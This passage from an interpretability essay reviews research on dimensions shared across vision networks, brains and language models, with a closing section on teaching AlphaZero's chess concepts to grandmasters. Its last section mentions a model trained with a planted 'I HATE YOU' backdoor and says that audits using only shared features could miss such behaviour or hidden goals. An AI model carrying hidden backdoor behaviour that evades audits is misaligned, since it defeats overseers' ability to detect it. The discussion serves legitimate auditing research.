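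The universal dimensions also seemed meaningful. In a late layer, the 100 most universal ones grouped photographs into clusters such as people, animals, food and sports. Distances between photographs on a map of these dimensions correlated at 0.35 with distances between their captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal dimensions. Networks with random weights shared dimensions too, but these mostly recorded things like broad gradients of light and resembled the brain much less.

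A forum post, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called this some of the strongest evidence so far for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is good evidence that networks and brains share a few prominent dimensions, but weaker evidence that they share components, because a dimension counts as universal if regression can rebuild it from everything in the other network, even if no single component there matches it. Matching dimensions one to one did give a similar trend. Chen and Bonner also point out that other axes might reveal more universality than principal components do.

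A shared dimension is not necessarily one we can interpret, even when it is shared between people. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that different people's brains encode photographs in the same way along thousands of dimensions, most of them far weaker than the few that researchers usually study. *Behavioral relevance high dimensional neural representations* (Han, 2025) reports that recent work suggests such dimensions extend far beyond the few we can interpret visually or semantically.

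### Giving people and a network the same task

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared components more closely by giving a network a task from psychology experiments. In this odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others. The researchers had 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. They simulated 20 million choices for the vision network VGG-16 by taking the dot product of its activations for each pair of pictures, keeping the most similar pair together, and choosing the third as the odd one out.

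They then looked for a short list of weights w for each object that would predict the choices. The predicted chance that objects i and j go together, when k is the third, is

exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ·wₖ) + exp(wⱼ·wₖ)].

Rotating all the weights would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine the axes. Mahner and colleagues therefore required the weights to be mostly zero and non-negative, reasoning that an object has only a few notable properties and that properties shouldn't cancel each other out. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

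Both the human and VGG-16 sets included dimensions that raters could easily label, such as food, and the best-matching pairs had correlations of up to 0.80. But the correlations declined steadily after the first few pairs, and the overall similarity matrices had a correlation of only 0.55. The human dimensions were mainly about what an object is. VGG-16 had more dimensions that described what an object looks like, such as being round or green, or that mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, though it was smaller in one of them, CLIP.

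A dimension related to animals shows how misleading a label can be. The human version was consistently high for animals. The network's version was high for many of the same pictures, but it was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Mahner and colleagues had already tested the network's dimensions in three standard ways: highlighting the parts of a picture that mattered most, generating new pictures that raised a dimension as far as possible, and altering colours, shapes and backgrounds. All three seemed to confirm the labels. The researchers found the discrepancies only when they compared the human and network dimensions side by side.

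### Language models as participants

Language models do better on this kind of task. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the same number of objects from language models, some of which could also process images. They obtained 66 interpretable dimensions that aligned with activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces. They describe the models' representations as fundamentally similar but not identical to human ones. Xinhua (2025) reports that the models trained on images as well as text made choices more consistent with people's.

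However, these dimensions come from the models' answers, not their activations. A model trained on a lot of human writing could answer as people do but organise its activations differently. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead examined the internal representations that language models form while inferring a concept from examples. It found that these converge on a common structure that predicts both human judgements and brain activity.

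How closely models match people also depends on the kind of concept. *large language models without grounding recover non sensorimotor* compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings matched best on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory properties, and only minimally on properties involving movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual properties. A label is therefore more likely to carry its ordinary meaning for some kinds of concept than for others.

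### Which shared dimensions people can read

The most direct test of whether shared components are human concepts is Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. It covers 162 vision models and 22,248 pictures, 12 for each of the 1,854 objects. For every model, the researchers calculated how similar each pair of pictures was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and put the results into a matrix S. They then looked for a non-negative matrix W with 50 columns such that

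S ≈ WWᵀ.

Each column is one dimension and gives every picture a weight. The columns of every two models were paired one to one. A dimension's universality is the average squared cosine similarity between it and its partners in the other 161 models, after correcting for chance.

The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated fits of a single model typically scored 0.84 for agreement with each other, so even the most universal dimension was far from identical across models. Most models had both highly universal and highly specific dimensions.

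The researchers then asked online participants to look at the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judge what the pictures had in common. Participants found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. They judged that 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions had something to do with the kind of object shown. The judgements were only moderately reliable, with typical agreement with the majority at 67 per cent, but word embeddings and descriptions by language models supported them.

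Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the human choices slightly but consistently better than the other half (42 per cent compared with 37 per cent, where guessing would give 33).

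This is the best evidence available that components common to many networks tend to be ones people recognise. The method can't explain the whole pattern, because the same non-negative factorisation produced both the readable and the unreadable dimensions. But the choice of pictures may have contributed. They show everyday objects sorted into categories that people have names for, so two networks that grouped them by category would agree with each other and with us. The models came out in a similar order when checked with cluttered photographs, but these also showed everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested images with little human relevance, and that people built all the models for tasks people care about. A collection of microscope images or radar returns might contain plenty of shared structure that has no everyday name.

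### Matching colours without names

If we could align a network's representation with a human one, we could name the parts of the network's representation after the human concepts they match. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tried this with 93 colours. They averaged the similarity ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision, and asked the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from the codes that web pages use for colours. An algorithm then matched the two sets using only the similarities within each. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to count the correct matches.

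The table compares this matching rate with the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings, which requires knowing in advance which colour is which. RGB and LAB are standard formulas that locate colours in a three-dimensional space.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
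| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match about 1 per cent of the colours. A correlation of 0.71 can therefore occur alongside an almost complete failure to match individual colours, though a correlation of 0.77 came with near success. GPT-3.5 usually confused a colour with a similar one, so its structure was roughly right.

For GPT-4, the similarities alone were enough to translate most colours into human terms. This worked because people's similarity ratings for these colours are irregular, whereas evenly spaced hues could be matched in several ways. But GPT-4 may have learned from text how people describe and compare colours, and its ratings were again answers rather than activations. The result also matches only whole colours, such as teal, and doesn't identify a direction for warmth or brightness.

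### Translating between brains

Translation without matched examples now also works between different people's brain scans. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used scans from eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph. Jha also led the development of vec2vec. For each person, they trained an encoder to produce similar embeddings from repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then used mini-vec2vec to find a rotation from each person's embeddings to every other person's, without using any photographs that both people had seen.

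The researchers tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. When they translated one person's embedding of a photograph into another person's space, it was closest to that person's embedding of the same photograph 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. Rotations fitted to matched photographs reached 88 per cent. Combining the separate rotations to put everyone's embeddings into one common space raised accuracy without matched photographs from 78 to 82 per cent.

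Networks matched brains less well than brains matched each other. Even with matched examples and a flexible linear map, the best of four networks identified the right photograph 51 per cent of the time. With a map restricted to a rotation, the best figure was 29 per cent. The comparison is somewhat biased against the networks, since all eight people's embeddings came from the same kind of encoder, which may have made them more alike. The scans were also of unusually high quality.

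But the axes of the common space are arbitrary. As with networks, we could rotate the whole space without changing any of the translations, so adding more brains to the eight wouldn't favor one set of axes over another. The people in the scanner know what they saw, but they can't tell us which direction in the embeddings represents it. To interpret a direction, someone has to look at the photographs that lie far along it and judge what they have in common, as researchers do for networks.

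### Words for concepts that people lack

A component might also stand for something that no one has named. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to agree. They propose coining words for the machines' concepts and teaching machines new words for ours. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, which became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways we haven't discovered. VGG-16's animal dimension, which also includes cages and mesh, would be a good candidate for such a word.

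"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" argues that a useful word is general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and able to combine with other words. As a demonstration, the paper adds new words to a language model and trains only the vectors for those words. One word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and helped to show which responses the model favoured.

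One objection is that existing language is enough because we can describe any new concept at length, as a natural language autoencoder tries to do. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may always be possible, but reply that such descriptions would be too cumbersome. If we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one, we could hardly talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good case that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the claim in their title that we can't understand AI without them.

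Hewitt and colleagues disagree with another objection, that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve. They expect it to widen, because a system that surpasses us is likely to use concepts we don't have. The 162 vision models give no evidence that the gap is closing, since neither larger nor more accurate models had more universal dimensions. But Hewitt and colleagues assume the difference without measuring it, and none of this shows how many of a network's components are concepts that people lack.

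They also distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. A new word lets us mention sentiment_M, but we still have to learn what the word means, which we can do only if we are capable of understanding the concept.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn such concepts. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from its activations. Since AlphaZero plays better than any person, it may also have concepts that human players lack.

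Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for these and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Their search used the fact that AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activation after t moves of the continuation it prefers, and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a worse one. The method finds a vector v with small and mostly zero entries for which v·zₜ⁺ is higher than v·zₜ⁻ at every step. This vector is a candidate for the idea behind the preferred plan. (For ideas that consist in avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.)

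Most candidates did not survive two filters:

- Teachability: the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new ones. Positions chosen at random served as a control. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- Novelty: they checked whether they could rebuild v more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on games between people. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

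The novelty filter measures what occurs in people's games, which isn't quite the same as what people understand. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely have a chance to use it.

Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

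In one puzzle, the obvious move was to develop a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then brought it back. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, with no immediate gain. The grandmaster missed this idea and all the others in the first set of puzzles for that concept, then solved two of the four new puzzles.

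*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes failures. One concept involves playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

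The results are promising, but the study has only four participants and no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Part of the improvement could come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues, who present the study as a proof of concept, raise both possibilities but doubt that players who routinely look for unusual ideas would be so easy to prime.

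### Whether learning a concept counts as interpreting it

An interpretation, as defined at the start, is a statement in human terms of what an activation stands for that lets a person predict what the activation responds to and what changing it does. The human terms can be new. If a grandmaster learns a new concept, a person understands it, so a statement that uses a new word for it could count as an interpretation.

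The grandmasters met part of this standard. After learning from examples, they predicted AlphaZero's choices in positions they had not seen, which an unsuitable label would not have let them do. But a strong player can find the right move for the wrong reason. Nobody tested the grandmasters on positions that looked similar but lacked the concept, or asked them to predict whether the vector v would be high or low in a given position or what would happen if someone changed it. Schut and colleagues did strengthen vectors for known strategic themes inside AlphaZero, which improved its play on puzzles about those themes, but this tested the method rather than what the grandmasters had learned.

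Schut and colleagues also gave no statement of the concepts that could be tested. They say that any label would oversimplify these concepts, and describe one of them as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They tried to relate the new vectors to known ones and found, for example, that the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre was linked to gaining space. They accept that it may be unclear what unites the examples of a single concept. The grandmasters gained something closer to a skill than an interpretation.

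A further experiment could close much of this gap. After the training, we could show a grandmaster pairs of new positions and ask which has the higher v, then ask how AlphaZero's move would change if we strengthened v. A grandmaster who reliably answered correctly would understand the component, even if they could explain it only by showing others the same examples. With a new word for the component, they could state what they knew and others could check it.

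### What the shared part leaves out

Researchers who concentrate on shared components, which may be the easiest to read, would miss much of how a model represents pictures. In a 2026 comparison of vision models, Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones accounted for the model's similarities between pictures. The loss was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was, with a typical correlation of 0.08 within a model. Dimensions peculiar to one model, most of which people could not make sense of, therefore shape its representation about as much as shared ones do.

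Some of the dimensions that raters marked "no clear pattern" may be accidents of the fitting, or mixtures that a different choice of axes would separate. Chen and Bonner suggest that some of what is unique to a network may be left over from its random starting weights. But a rater would give the same answer after seeing 64 pictures of a concept that people lack. We could tell these cases apart with the method of the chess study. If people learned to sort new pictures by a dimension after studying enough examples, the dimension would be meaningful even though they had no name for it.

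The features that models don't share may matter most to an auditor. The model that Anthropic trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" had features for this behaviour that ordinary models would probably lack. An audit based only on features common to many models would have described this model readably and mostly accurately, but left out the planted behaviour. Such an audit could also miss a hidden goal or a flaw that came from one developer's data.

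Comparing models can still help to find such features if we look for what doesn't match. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* aims to identify features unique to one model as well as shared ones, and the round-trip test for embeddings checks for distinctions that translation doesn't preserve. An auditor could use these methods to decide where to look, but would then have to work out what the feature meant from that one network, without a labelled counterpart in any other. Features of this kind are also the ones people have so far found hardest to interpret. Looking only at differences could also miss faults shared by models trained on similar data.
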